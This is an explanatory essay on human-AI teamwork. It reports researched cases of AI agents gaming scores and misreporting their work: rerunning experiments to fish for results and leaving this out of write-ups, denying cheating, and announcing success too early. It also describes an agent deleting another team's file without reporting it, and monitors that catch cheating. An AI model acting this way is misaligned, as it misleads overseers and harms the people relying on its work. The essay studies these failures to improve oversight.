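Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup launched in December 2026, shows how widely agents differ. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks and measured the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Cheating included tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary. The scenarios covered 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent had to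 free up space in file storage shared by several software teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
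| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences near the top of the table mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be noise. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but according to Faisal it pays for the public ones itself.

Even at the lowest rate, 0.8% of runs, an agent given 100 tasks like these would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once, assuming the runs were independent. Everyday work may prompt cheating less often than the test scenarios. But the overseer would also have seen the agent behave well dozens of times in a row, and people tend to stop checking at that point.

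Asking the agent afterwards whether it followed the rules is a weak safeguard. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models tested by the UK institute, AISI, cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. AISI used an automated monitor to read each model's full sequence of reasoning and actions and flag any step that went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. Because the monitor could miss some of these steps, AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

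### What agents write about their own work

An overseer often sees only the final report of a long task. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, compared such reports with what the agents had done. Their research group, Epoch AI, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. The agents had to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. For comparison, Epoch AI used a recent technique by human researchers that neither model had seen.

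Sol's method achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, after the researchers allowed for its slower training and excluded gains from rerunning experiments. Fable 5's method achieved no improvement. Neither agent's write-up made this clear. When they struggled to make progress, both agents repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would produce some better scores.

Rerunning a useless method can make it look good. Suppose a method has no effect, and its scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 2. The best of ten runs will score about 53 on average, and a reader who sees only that score will take it for progress.

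The agents' transcripts showed that both had recognised the reruns would inflate their results. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of the model saved during training). In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol left them out of its write-up entirely. Both agents also barely acknowledged the earlier work that the methods drew on.

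Owen and Bye do not call the write-ups directly untrue, and they are unsure whether the behaviour was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. The compact requires more than avoiding false statements, because each party relies on the other to pass on what it needs to know. A report can mislead by omission even if every sentence is true. The researchers had to check each result themselves, which removed much of the benefit of delegating the work.

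This was a single research problem, so it can't show how often agents' reports mislead in general. But a third model, GPT-6 Astra, showed the same fault on the same task. Its training data had probably included the human technique, and it based its method on that technique without saying so.

Agents can also learn defection from their teammates. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six models. Agents rarely cheated alone, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. The habit carried over to a new problem, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. An overseer of several agents may therefore need to both reject a cheat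 and remove it from the shared record.

Reports from everyday use are plentiful but harder to interpret. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier sorted them into overlapping categories, labelling 43% as overeagerness, 17% as destructive actions and only 6% as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints. Users can also report only what they notice, and a deleted folder is easier to notice than a skipped check, so the collection probably understates unannounced defection.

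### A restricted compact

Klein, Woods and their co-authors wrote in 2004 that no automation then in existence or on the horizon could enter fully into the kind of compact people make with each other. They suggested that a machine might eventually join a restricted compact and take part as a young child or a novice does. It would interpret language and events too literally, overlook important parts of the interaction, anticipate poorly and miss nuance.

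People work with such partners by changing the work. An adult who bakes with a five-year-old lets the child stir, handles the hot tray, and doesn't count on the child to notice that something is burning. Adult teams make similar allowances. Klein and colleagues give the example of international peacekeeping missions, whose members may struggle to maintain a strong compact across distance and culture. Some teams in this position simplify their plans because they know they can't manage complex interactions.

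Some of the limits listed in 2004 have weakened a great deal. Language models can usually make sense of vague requests, abbreviations and hints that would have defeated earlier software. They are less dependable at understanding the other party over a long task. Mirsky and colleagues report that models succeed on tests of inferring what people think, but that their performance varies with the wording. A model may also give a plausible account of someone's intentions but then fail to keep to it, or fail to revise it when new evidence arrives. Models still don't reliably anticipate what people will want, either. The agent that wrote to people connected with Davos was able to negotiate a sponsorship, but it did not check whether Heyneman would want to pay for one.

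An AI also differs from a novice in that its mistakes can be harder to notice. Novices usually hesitate, ask questions and produce work that looks unfinished, so their colleagues know to check it, but a language model can describe a failed experiment as fluently as a successful one. The limits that worried researchers in 2004 were mostly in what agents could understand. An agent may now understand the agreement well enough and still not keep it, as in Epoch AI's test, where both agents had recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores.

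A restricted compact for such an agent would therefore set different limits. The overseer could give it difficult work but not let it spend money or delete files. They could also write down each requirement and have the agent mark it at the end as met, not met or not checked. Mirsky and colleagues recommend that the software coordinating an agent's work keep track of responsibilities and outstanding commitments, so that a failure leads to coordination with the people involved and not just another attempt. Yao would have courts use the interaction log to find where an agent departed from what its user authorised. Both ideas work best if the software records events as they happen, because a summary the agent writes afterwards could leave out the step that matters.

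### Assistant or teammate

Researchers have long disagreed about whether to call a machine a "teammate". William Clancey, a computer scientist who has studied how people and software agents work together, would call it an "assistant". An assistant helps with a project that serves someone else's purpose, so calling a machine an assistant doesn't imply that it has a stake in the result.

A more demanding objection comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared cooperative activity. As Yao sets it out, two parties act together, and not merely side by side, only if they meet five conditions:

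1. Each intends that they carry out the activity together.
2. Each party's plan depends on the other's contribution.
3. Each adjusts to what the other does and intends.
4. Each remains committed for as long as the other does.
5. Both know all of this about each other, and know that they know it.

Yao argues that current AI systems do not meet these conditions, because they form no such intentions, hold no real commitments and cannot take part in common knowledge. Their behavior still resembles shared activity, since they adjust to feedback, divide a user's goal into steps and keep track of a conversation. Yao calls this a "functional illusion" of cooperation and warns that it leads people to delegate more and supervise less.

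Klein and colleagues defend the term as a guide to design. Someone designing a team player has to consider whether people will be able to predict the machine, redirect it and learn in time that it is having trouble, all of which a designer who aims only for more autonomy can overlook. None of this requires the machine to have intentions. In their 2004 article on the ten challenges, Klein and colleagues also rejected the advice that good automation should be barely noticeable, because people need to think of the machine as a participant to coordinate with it.

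The two sides disagree less than their argument over the word suggests, because those who favour "team player" had already conceded that machines could not enter a full compact. The term is useful as a standard for engineers because it is hard to meet, and an agent that hides its failures does not meet it. Sellers who put the term on a product's label are making buyers a promise, and many current agents cheat too often to give buyers much reason to believe it. Calling the agent an "assistant" would not solve this problem, because people also expect a human assistant to tell them when a job is unfinished.

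### Feeling like a team

Users form their own impressions of these systems, whatever researchers call them, and *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* offers two questionnaires for measuring those impressions. On the Perceived Cooperativity Scale, people rate 14 statements about the partner, such as "I had the feeling that the agent could communicate its status to me", from 1 to 6. The statements are based on eight qualities of a good partner in joint activity, including observability, directability and awareness of its own limitations. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements about the team as a whole, the person's own contribution and the partner's.

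The researchers tested the scales with 409 people in three settings: a card game, fact-checking with a chatbot, and a planner for charging stops on car journeys. The card game, Hanabi, tests coordination well because players cannot see their own cards and depend on a few permitted hints from their partner. Ninety-four students each played with another person, a program whose rules came from human play, and a program that had learned by playing with the rule-based one.

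| Partner | Average perceived cooperativity (1 to 6) |
|---|---|
| Another person | 4.1 |
| Rule-based program | 3.7 |
| Learned program | 2.4 |

The rule-based program scored close to the human partner on the questionnaires, even though the students had already learned which partners were human. Few people would say that a fixed set of card-playing rules has shared intentions, so a high score is poor evidence that a partner has them. The scores fit better with interpredictability, because the students could more easily follow a style of play that came from people.

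The scales do not establish whether a team that feels cooperative also performs well. They are designed to measure people's experience of working together, not its results, and were checked mainly against other opinions. Perceived cooperativity correlated strongly with how competent people thought the partner was (0.74 on average) and somewhat less with how useful they found it (0.53). The learned program may have scored low because people noticed poor performance, since programs trained with a single partner tend to make more mistakes with anyone else. But its play was also harder to interpret, and the ratings cannot separate the two explanations.

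Impressions of an agent are most likely to differ from its results when it defects without warning. An overseer who has just read a false report that every customer record arrived safely would probably agree that the agent communicated its status well, and would change their mind only when a customer whose record was missing called. Researchers who use these scales could test for this by planting a false completion report in some tasks and collecting ratings before and after participants learn that it was false.

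## How shared understanding is built, lost and repaired

During an operation on a bulging blood vessel in a patient's brain, the senior anaesthetist left to check on another case. The patient's heart rate then dropped. The resident anaesthetist treated the drop and paged his senior, but the treatment overshot and the heart began to race. The senior anaesthetist came back, glanced at the monitors and said, "Nice and tachycardic", meaning the heart was beating fast. The resident replied, "Yeah, well, better than nice and bradycardic", meaning that a fast heartbeat was better than a slow one.

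With those last three words, the resident told his senior that the original problem had been a slow heart, which is the worse of the two in this kind of surgery. They could then work out together why it had happened. Klein and colleagues use the exchange to show that common ground lets people be very brief, and that even brief remarks help maintain it.

### What common ground consists of

Following Clark, Klein and colleagues divide common ground into three parts:

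- Initial common ground is what the parties bring with them, including general knowledge, the conventions of the job and what they know about each other. Both anaesthetists knew the medical terms and knew that a fast heart was better than a slow one in this operation.
- Public events so far are what has happened since the work began, including steps that nobody can undo and precedents for how the team handles things.
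- The current state of the activity is what the parties can observe now, such as the readings on the monitors.

The senior anaesthetist had the initial knowledge and could see the current state, but he had missed an event. From the monitors alone, he could have concluded that the fast heart rate was the original problem. An AI agent starting a new session can be in a similar position if it can read the current version of every file but has no record of why the overseer rejected an earlier one.

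On this account, common ground is a process rather than a state of knowing the same things. Teams maintain it through six activities. They prepare by agreeing on terms and routines before the work starts. During the work, they add reminders and clarifications, tell each other about changes that someone missed, and monitor one another for signs that their understanding is diverging. They also detect anomalies that suggest they have lost common ground, and then repair it. An overseer who writes one long prompt and corrects the finished result uses only preparation and repair, so a misunderstanding can affect all the work in between.

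How much understanding is enough depends on the task. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) define the grounding criterion as both parties believing that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes. A nod may be enough in small talk, but two people drawing up a contract will check each other's understanding much more closely. They add that people try to minimise the total effort of both parties, which often means saying something rough and letting the listener ask about it instead of composing a perfect sentence. This works badly when the listener guesses instead of asking.

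Koschmann and LeBaron (2003), in *Reconsidering Common Ground*, had difficulty applying Clark's model to a recording of abdominal surgery, and called common ground "a confusing metaphor rather than a useful explanatory mechanism". Their criticism is strongest if common ground is supposed to be a store of shared facts that someone could inspect. Experiments on AI mostly count questions, acknowledgements and corrections, which researchers can observe, unlike such a store.

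### The joint action ladder

A message has to succeed at four successive steps, which Clark called the joint action ladder. Suppose one author emails another to say they need to talk about their paper.

1. Attend: the recipient notices that the email has arrived. A fault in the email system could prevent this.
2. Perceive: the recipient takes in the words. Someone with hundreds of unread emails might open this one and miss the details.
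3. Understand: the recipient grasps what the sender meant.
4. Act: the recipient does something about it, which includes letting the sender know how far up the ladder they got.

Each step depends on the ones below it. If the recipient replies, "I'm free all tomorrow afternoon", the sender can safely assume that they noticed, read and understood the email. Clark called this downward evidence. Inferring a higher step from a lower one is risky, because a message can fail at any step. A receipt can show that someone opened an email, but not that they read it or agreed with it.

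Even downward evidence depends on whether the action fits the request. Clark and Brennan quote a Marx Brothers joke in which Groucho says he wants Chico to meet Mr Jones, and Chico asks where he should meet him. Chico heard every word, but his answer shows that he missed the meaning. Groucho can correct him at once because the answer is obviously wrong, whereas a misunderstanding does more damage when it leads to an action that looks right.

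### The Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown

Klein and colleagues tell a story about Gary, who had given a talk in Scotland on decision making. An audience member asked him to repeat it in Vienna, but he couldn't go, so he arranged for his colleague Dave to give it. Gary asked his assistant, Veronica, to give Dave the Scotland presentation, and she sent Dave the slides. The day before Dave left, Gary was surprised to find him under pressure to put materials together. When they went through the slides, Gary asked where the exercise handouts were, but Dave had never heard of them. Gary had meant "presentation" to include everything he had used in Scotland, but Veronica thought he meant the slide file.

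The researchers call this pattern the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. It has four steps:

1. Gary believes that Dave has the handouts.
2. Dave doesn't have them, and doesn't know that he is supposed to.
3. Dave therefore doesn't ask for them.
4. Gary takes the lack of a question as confirmation that Dave has them.

The fourth step is a mistake because Dave would have been just as silent if he had received everything. Clark and Brennan argue that people ordinarily look for positive evidence that they have been understood, such as an acknowledgement, a fitting reply or continued attention. Gary had some evidence, since Dave confirmed that Veronica had sent him the materials. But this showed only that a file had arrived, and Gary inferred from it that Dave had understood.

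The gap tends to widen. Once Gary believes that Dave has the handouts, he interprets whatever Dave says next to fit that belief and explains away anything odd. People often discover the problem only when something happens that makes no sense to them, and sometimes only after an accident. Klein and colleagues consider such breakdowns inevitable, however thorough the documentation, because people see different data, have different workloads and often receive instructions without the reasons for them.

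A truthful answer can also prolong a breakdown. In a flight simulation, researchers gave an airline crew a fuel leak in one wing. The crew suspected a faulty gauge. The captain realised that a real leak would make the wing lighter and change how the aircraft handled, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, "Are you having any trouble?" The first officer said no. The crew took another ten minutes to work out that they were losing fuel.

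When the crew watched the recording afterwards, the captain and flight engineer thought they knew where the blame lay, but the first officer disagreed. The aircraft had been handling badly, and he had been so busy keeping it level that he lost track of their discussion and assumed they already knew about the leak. When the captain asked whether he was having trouble, he honestly said no, because he was managing to keep the wings level. The captain needed to ask whether the aircraft was out of balance, because a leak would unbalance it and a faulty gauge would not. An overseer who asks an AI agent "Any problems?" makes the same mistake. The agent may answer no because every test passed, when the overseer wanted to know whether the tests covered the new feature.

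### When a coding agent replies "Done"

Suppose an overseer asks a coding agent to add pagination to an online shop's product list. The overseer wants numbered pages because staff send customers links to particular pages. The agent builds a list that loads more products as the customer scrolls, and replies "Done".

The overseer believes the agent knows that the pages need numbers. The agent doesn't know about the links, and nothing in the request indicates that it is missing information, so it doesn't ask. The overseer takes its silence as confirmation. The misunderstanding can persist through further work. If the overseer asks for sale items on the first page, the agent puts them at the top of the list, and the result looks right at a glance. The overseer discovers the problem only when someone tries to send a customer a link to page four.

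The agent acted on the request without cheating or hiding anything, but the overseer has seen only its report. "Done" seems to come from the top of the ladder, but it gives no evidence about the third step, understanding, because the agent would have written the same word whichever version it had built.

The mix-up over pagination is a real example from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20,574 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. The researchers used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer pushed back against something the agent had done. The agent had misread the developer's intent in 27% of these episodes, and in 44% of those misreadings the request had left out something important. In 23% of all episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by announcing success too early. Misunderstandings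 and other failures became less frequent between early 2025 and April 2026, but misreporting made up a growing share of the failures.

Tang and colleagues also found that 91% of the episodes with a visible resolution needed the developer's correction. The researchers counted an episode only if the developer had complained, so this figure is weak evidence of how often agents correct themselves, and the data leave out every case where a developer wrongly believed an agent's claim that the work was done.

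### Repeating, interpreting and asking why

The agent could have repeated the instruction before starting work. Repetition works well for information that has to be exact. Clark and Brennan report that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time. But repetition confirms only that the listener perceived the words. The reply "I will add pagination to the product list" would have been true of either version.

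Listeners reveal more of what they understood when they state their interpretation, because they have to choose new words. When one speaker in Clark and Brennan's recordings mentions a young gentleman from the park, the other asks whether he means Joe Wright. If the coding agent had written, "Customers will see more products as they scroll, with no page numbers," the overseer would have spotted the mistake before the agent wrote any code.

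Klein and colleagues doubt that reporting back works well in general. People don't report choices they haven't noticed making. Veronica could have told Gary that she had sent Dave the file named "Scotland", which might have prompted him to ask about the handouts. But she would probably have gone into such detail only if she was unsure whether to send the handouts, and in that case she would have asked.

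An overseer can partly address this objection by requiring an agent to state its interpretation every time, even when it registers no doubt. But the statement may still leave out the choice that matters. If the agent had written, "I'll add pagination so that the list loads faster", the overseer would have agreed without noticing the misunderstanding.

Explaining the purpose can settle choices that neither party has noticed. Klein and colleagues think Gary could best have avoided the problem by telling Veronica that he wanted Dave to run the same programme in Vienna. The coding agent could have prompted a similar explanation by asking what people would use the pages for. The answer would have ruled out scrolling and settled whether each page needed its own web address.

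An instruction is easier to overturn when the reason for it isn't passed on. Klein and colleagues describe a flight from Dallas to Miami whose dispatcher changed the route to avoid thunderstorms. He explained the reason to the captain and cleared the change with the first air traffic control centre. The next centre, which had incomplete information about the weather, put the aircraft back on its original route. The captain accepted this because he assumed the controllers knew about the storms. The aircraft became trapped behind the storms, circled until it ran low on fuel, and had to fly through the bad weather to land.

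A purpose can still be too vague to settle a detail, and an agent can draw the wrong conclusion from it. Questions also take up the overseer's time, so the agent has to choose which ones to ask. *CONTRA* (2026) proposes that a coding agent write programs based on different possible answers to a question, and ask it only if those programs would behave differently. On a benchmark of coding tasks, this method chose questions better than three alternatives. Two left the decision to the model, which often missed necessary questions, and the third asked many unnecessary ones. With this method, an agent would ask the pagination question, provided it thought of both versions.

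### How well language models build common ground

Language models ask questions and check understanding much less often than people do in the same position. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) used 300 human conversations about emotional support, English lessons and charitable donations. GPT-3.5 wrote its own version of each message from the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, given the same conversation history. Its messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. In the emotional support conversations, people asked follow-up questions in 28% of their messages, GPT-3.5 in 11% and GPT-4 in 12%.

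Training seems to be part of the cause. Developers often train models on pairs of answers, with one marked as better. When the researchers trained Mistral 7B, an open model, this way, it became worse at asking and acknowledging at the points where people had done so. In the training data, 14% of the answers marked as better contained questions, compared with 18% of the others. Instructing GPT-3.5 to ask more questions raised its follow-up rate to 42%, well above the human rate, but did little to make it ask at the right moments.

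Users then have to do the repairs. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared real conversations with Bing Chat and OpenAI's models to conversations in which a person played the assistant, though the tasks differed, which makes direct comparison hard. Users corrected the AI in 18% of their messages but the human assistant in only 3%. Both AI and human assistants asked clarifying questions in just 2% of their turns, so a low rate is not a fault in itself. But the AI assistants gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, against 5% for the human assistants, and the AI assistants' frequent acknowledgements gave a false impression of understanding.

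Misunderstandings also tended to cluster. In one set of conversations, the chance that a user's message dealt with a misunderstanding was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% right after another such message. Early misunderstandings may cause later ones, although some requests may be harder throughout.

To test models directly, Shaikh and colleagues built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests from real users. A model scores by asking a question when the request calls for one and answering directly when it doesn't. Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They were right 96% of the time on requests that called for a direct answer, but only 2% of the time on requests that called for a question. These scores may exaggerate the problem, because a program that predicts users' next messages decided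 which requests called for a question. It put a request about the causes of tailbone pain in that group, though many people would want an immediate answer.

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested whether a person and an AI build common ground as they work together. In its puzzle, a Helper sees a target pattern of four pieces. A Worker has 24 pieces, many of them similar, and has to recreate the pattern from the Helper's text messages. Each pair solved a practice puzzle and then four more that used the same pieces in new arrangements, so they could develop shorthand such as "the spiral". Forty people each worked with GPT-4.1, half as the Helper and half as the Worker. In half of the pairs, the Helper could see the Worker's board.

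Pairs solved significantly more puzzles when the Helper could see the board. In earlier studies, human pairs without a shared view made up for it by talking and checking more. Pairs with GPT-4.1 that lacked a shared view used about as many words as those that had one, but asked fewer clarifying questions and made fewer repairs. Most of their messages presented a piece or accepted what the other had said. Accuracy did not improve over the four puzzles, with or without a shared view.

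Some possible reasons appear in the chat logs. When one Worker asked, "is that right?", GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next piece. Another person told it to rotate a piece and had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle. People adapted more than GPT-4.1 did, for instance by picking up the identification numbers it used for the pieces.

The study had only ten people in each combination of role and view, and no human pairs did the same task for comparison. Poelitz and colleagues limit their conclusions to GPT-4.1, but *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) found that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also seldom ask for clarification in this puzzle.

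If the AI doesn't ask, the person can still question its answer, but models respond very differently. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) gave five models about 5,100 mathematical problems, roughly half of them unsolvable, and then challenged each answer. On the solvable problems, GPT-4o kept more than 99% of its right answers but also repeated over 70% of its wrong ones. A version of DeepSeek-R1 corrected 62 to 70% of its mistakes but also gave up many right answers.

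For the overseer, the second pattern can be worse. The DeepSeek model got about 95 of every 100 solvable problems right at first, but when asked "Are you sure?", it kept only 57% of those right answers. Asking every time would therefore fix about three mistakes and lose about 41 right answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 98% of its right answers but corrected at most a quarter of its mistakes. Whether a model changes its answer after a vague challenge is therefore poor evidence of whether the original answer was wrong.

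Getting models to ask more questions can make people check the answers less. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received three prepared responses, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task. For example, the assistant might ask whether the person wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend one that matched their answer but would arrive after the deadline.

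People who had answered questions felt better understood, but spent 55 seconds reviewing each response, compared with 81 for the other group. They accepted 76% of the correct responses, against 61% for the other group, and 52% of the faulty ones, against 39%. Both acceptance rates were higher by a similar amount, so the questions made people more likely to accept responses but no better at telling correct ones from faulty ones.

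Some of this increase may have occurred because the questions also let the assistant match people's preferences. But that does not easily explain why people who had answered questions were less likely to point out the broken requirement when it concerned something the assistant had asked about (23%) than when it concerned something else (37%). A good question should also prevent some errors, but the experiment left out this main benefit of asking because the researchers fixed the number of errors in advance.

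## Showing what the AI is doing and what it will do next

The overseer who wanted numbered pages found the mistake only after the coding agent had finished. Anyone who saw the agent start on an endless list could have stopped it within minutes, even though it never asked a question. Catching a mistake this early requires observability, which an agent can lack even when it records everything it does.

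### Why a full record is not enough

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) lists several questions that pilots of highly automated airliners often asked about their aircraft's computers in the 1990s: What is it doing now? What will it do next? Why did it do this? How did I get into this mode? The cockpit displays already showed data about the automation, but crews seldom discovered a misunderstanding by reading them. One pilot said that changes could always "sneak in unless you stare at it".

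Woods and Sarter distinguish observability from data availability. Data is available if it exists somewhere in some form. A machine is more observable the less mental work a person has to do to get meaning out of that data.

Suppose an agent takes 400 actions while copying a company's customer records, and its log gives the time, command and result of each. The overseer would need 100 minutes to read the log at 15 seconds an entry. Afterward, they might still not know why the agent went back to the orders table. They might not know what it would do next either, because the log covers only past actions. A one-line message would help more: "Copying orders again because 300 rows failed; invoices next."

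People who investigate a failure afterwards can easily miss this problem because they know which entry mattered. Woods and Sarter describe "going sour" accidents, in which people and automation turn a minor event into a serious one through a series of small misjudgments and miscommunications. One sign of such an accident is that reviewers say all the necessary data was available and wonder why nobody put it together. Finding the decisive line in an agent's log afterwards doesn't show that an overseer could have found it in time.

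Woods and Sarter's critical test of observability is whether a display helps people notice more than they were looking for or expecting. A searchable log does poorly on this test because the overseer has to suspect a problem before searching for it.

Observability also has to extend into the future. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) calls this extension predictability, and defines it to cover both what the machine intends to do and where the situation is heading if nothing changes. An agent could accurately announce that it will copy the invoices next and still leave out something the overseer needs to know, such as that the disk will be full by midnight at the current rate.

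### How a runway change deleted the altitude limits

The flight software that deleted pilots' altitude limits after a runway change gave its users plenty of data but very little observability. Sarter and Woods (2000) report the case in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, a study of full simulated flights on the Airbus A320, one of the most automated airliners of the time. Klein and colleagues explain that the software's designers had made a new entry replace the old one, so entering the second runway erased the limits even though they still applied. The software also signalled that it had accepted the change.

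The acknowledgement was accurate, but it covered only the runway, and the pilot had reason to think that nothing else had changed. The only evidence of a change was the absence of two symbols, and people are much less likely to notice something missing than something new. When Woods and Sarter showed designers evidence of such breakdowns, the designers often replied that the software had performed as designed, which would have been true here.

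Klein and colleagues report that 14 of the 18 pilots (78%) noticed the problem at some point, but only two (11%) noticed it in time to recover. A researcher who measured only whether people eventually detect an error would not have distinguished those two from the 12 who noticed too late.

Woods and Sarter use the term "automation surprise" for when automation does something its users did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. The surprise comes some time after people's expectations stop matching what the machine will actually do, because they usually discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour, such as when it flies straight through the altitude where they expected it to level off.

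By then they may have little time. An aircraft 500 feet above a limit and descending at 1,500 feet a minute will cross it in 20 seconds. If the software had announced that it was deleting the limits when the pilot changed the runway, the pilot could have re-entered them before they were needed.

According to Woods and Sarter, automation surprises are most likely when three conditions occur together:

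- The machine acts without an immediately preceding instruction from its human partner.
- The person has gaps in their understanding of how the machine works in different situations.
- The machine gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

All three were present in the simulator. The pilots had not asked the software to delete anything, they did not know the rule it followed, and the display barely changed. Training could have taught them this rule, but instructors told Woods and Sarter that they had time to teach only a basic set of modes and that pilots learned the rest on the job.

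Real crews have run into the same fault. A bulletin from ASRS, NASA's system for collecting aviation safety reports, includes accounts from two A320 crews and a Boeing 757 crew, and warns that changing the runway can make the flight computer drop earlier altitude restrictions. An MD-90 crew learned that a runway change on departure could also delete part of the programmed route. The bulletin tells pilots to check every waypoint and restriction after changing any part of a route. Checking can catch the deletion, but it adds work just when air traffic control has changed the crew's plans. Woods and Sarter call the general pattern the escalation principle: as a situation gets harder and faster, people have to monitor and communicate more. A machine that is awkward to follow therefore demands the most attention when people are already busiest.

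Pilots can also miss an error that produces an obvious change in the aircraft's path. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995), 12 airline pilots flew landing approaches in a simulator by setting the angle of descent. On one approach, an experimenter switched the autopilot to a mode that controls vertical speed instead, and the aircraft began to descend too fast. Ten of the 12 did not notice this before the aircraft was well below its intended path.

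At 140 knots, a three-degree descent loses about 740 feet a minute. If the autopilot were in a different mode and treated the same "3" as thousands of feet a minute, the aircraft would descend about four times as fast.

Both experiments were small, and the researchers chose situations likely to cause trouble, so the results don't show how often pilots miss such errors on ordinary flights. Woods and Sarter say these breakdowns happen occasionally in real operations and mostly do no harm, because experienced crews work around the machine's faults. An overseer who is new to an AI agent doesn't have that kind of experience.

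### What good feedback has in common

Before Christoffersen and Woods made observability a design requirement, Woods and Sarter had set out three properties of feedback that support it:

- It is transition-oriented, which means that it draws attention to events and changes as well as showing the current state.
- It is future-oriented, so people can see what should happen next and when.
- It is pattern-based, so people can spot something abnormal at a glance without reading and combining separate pieces of data.

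Woods and Sarter's example of a good display is the moving map in a cockpit, which shows the aircraft, its route and the turns ahead in one picture. A pilot who has entered the wrong waypoint sees the route line heading off in a strange direction. Woods and Sarter wanted a similar display for descents but thought it would be much harder to design, because it would have to show three dimensions of space as well as time.

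Such a display could have prevented the altitude surprise. It might show the planned descent as a line and each altitude limit as a gate the line has to pass through. When the pilot changed the runway, the gates would turn red and a label would show that the software had removed the limits.

Adding a separate alert for deleted limits would be simpler, but Woods and Sarter warn against fixing problems one at a time. Each fix adds another symbol or sound, until people cannot pick out the one that matters. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises evidence for this from Rayo and colleagues, who re-analysed 18 aviation incidents and accidents. They found that too many alerts could hide the cues crews needed to diagnose a fault, that one automated system could conceal another's misbehaviour, and that crews could be unsure which system had authority over what.

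Overseers will face similar problems if they give work to several AI agents at once. One agent may repair the damage another is doing, so the combined result looks normal until the repairs fail. An overseer who adds an AI reviewer has to follow the reviewer as well as the agents, and Woods notes that using automation to monitor other automation creates new demands for observability. He proposes "What's Next" diagrams, which show what each software agent in a group will do, given everything else going on. So far only custom-made examples exist, and nobody has built tools to produce the diagrams at scale.

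### What an agent should show about its intentions

Klein and colleagues want a machine to signal its current goals, its state of knowledge and its upcoming actions. With the warnings about changes and limits that Woods and Sarter recommend, this gives six things for an AI agent to show. In the record-copying task, they might look like this:

| What to show | Example |
|---|---|
| Current goal | Give the sales team a complete copy by Friday |
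| Plan | Copy customers, then orders, then invoices, and check each table |
| Next action | Lock the orders table for five minutes at 14:10 |
| Assumptions | "Archived" means closed accounts; nobody will edit records during the copy |
| Changes of plan | New destination server; the new plan omits the office-hours speed limit |
| Nearness to limits | Third attempt at this table; disk 92% full |

When a machine states its goal, people can see whether it differs from their own. Klein and colleagues use the example of an online route planner that offers the fastest route, the shortest route or one without motorways. A traveller in a strange city may want the least confusing route, which depends on what she already knows and which landmarks she would recognise. If the planner labels its suggestion "fastest", she at least knows that the route was not chosen for being easy to follow.

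Assumptions matter because a machine can act sensibly on a false picture of the world. Woods traces this concern to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1950 about literal-minded machines that cannot tell whether their model of the world is accurate. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, fit this description. In each, a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and flight software repeatedly pushed it down, as would have been appropriate if the reading had been correct. The pilots in the first crash did not know the software existed, so they had no reason to suspect that it was acting on a false reading.

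An AI agent can make the same kind of mistake if it assumes a live database is a test copy and deletes records to start over. If the agent states this assumption before deleting anything, the overseer has a chance to correct it. But an agent can state only the assumptions it has identified, and those may not include the dangerous ones.

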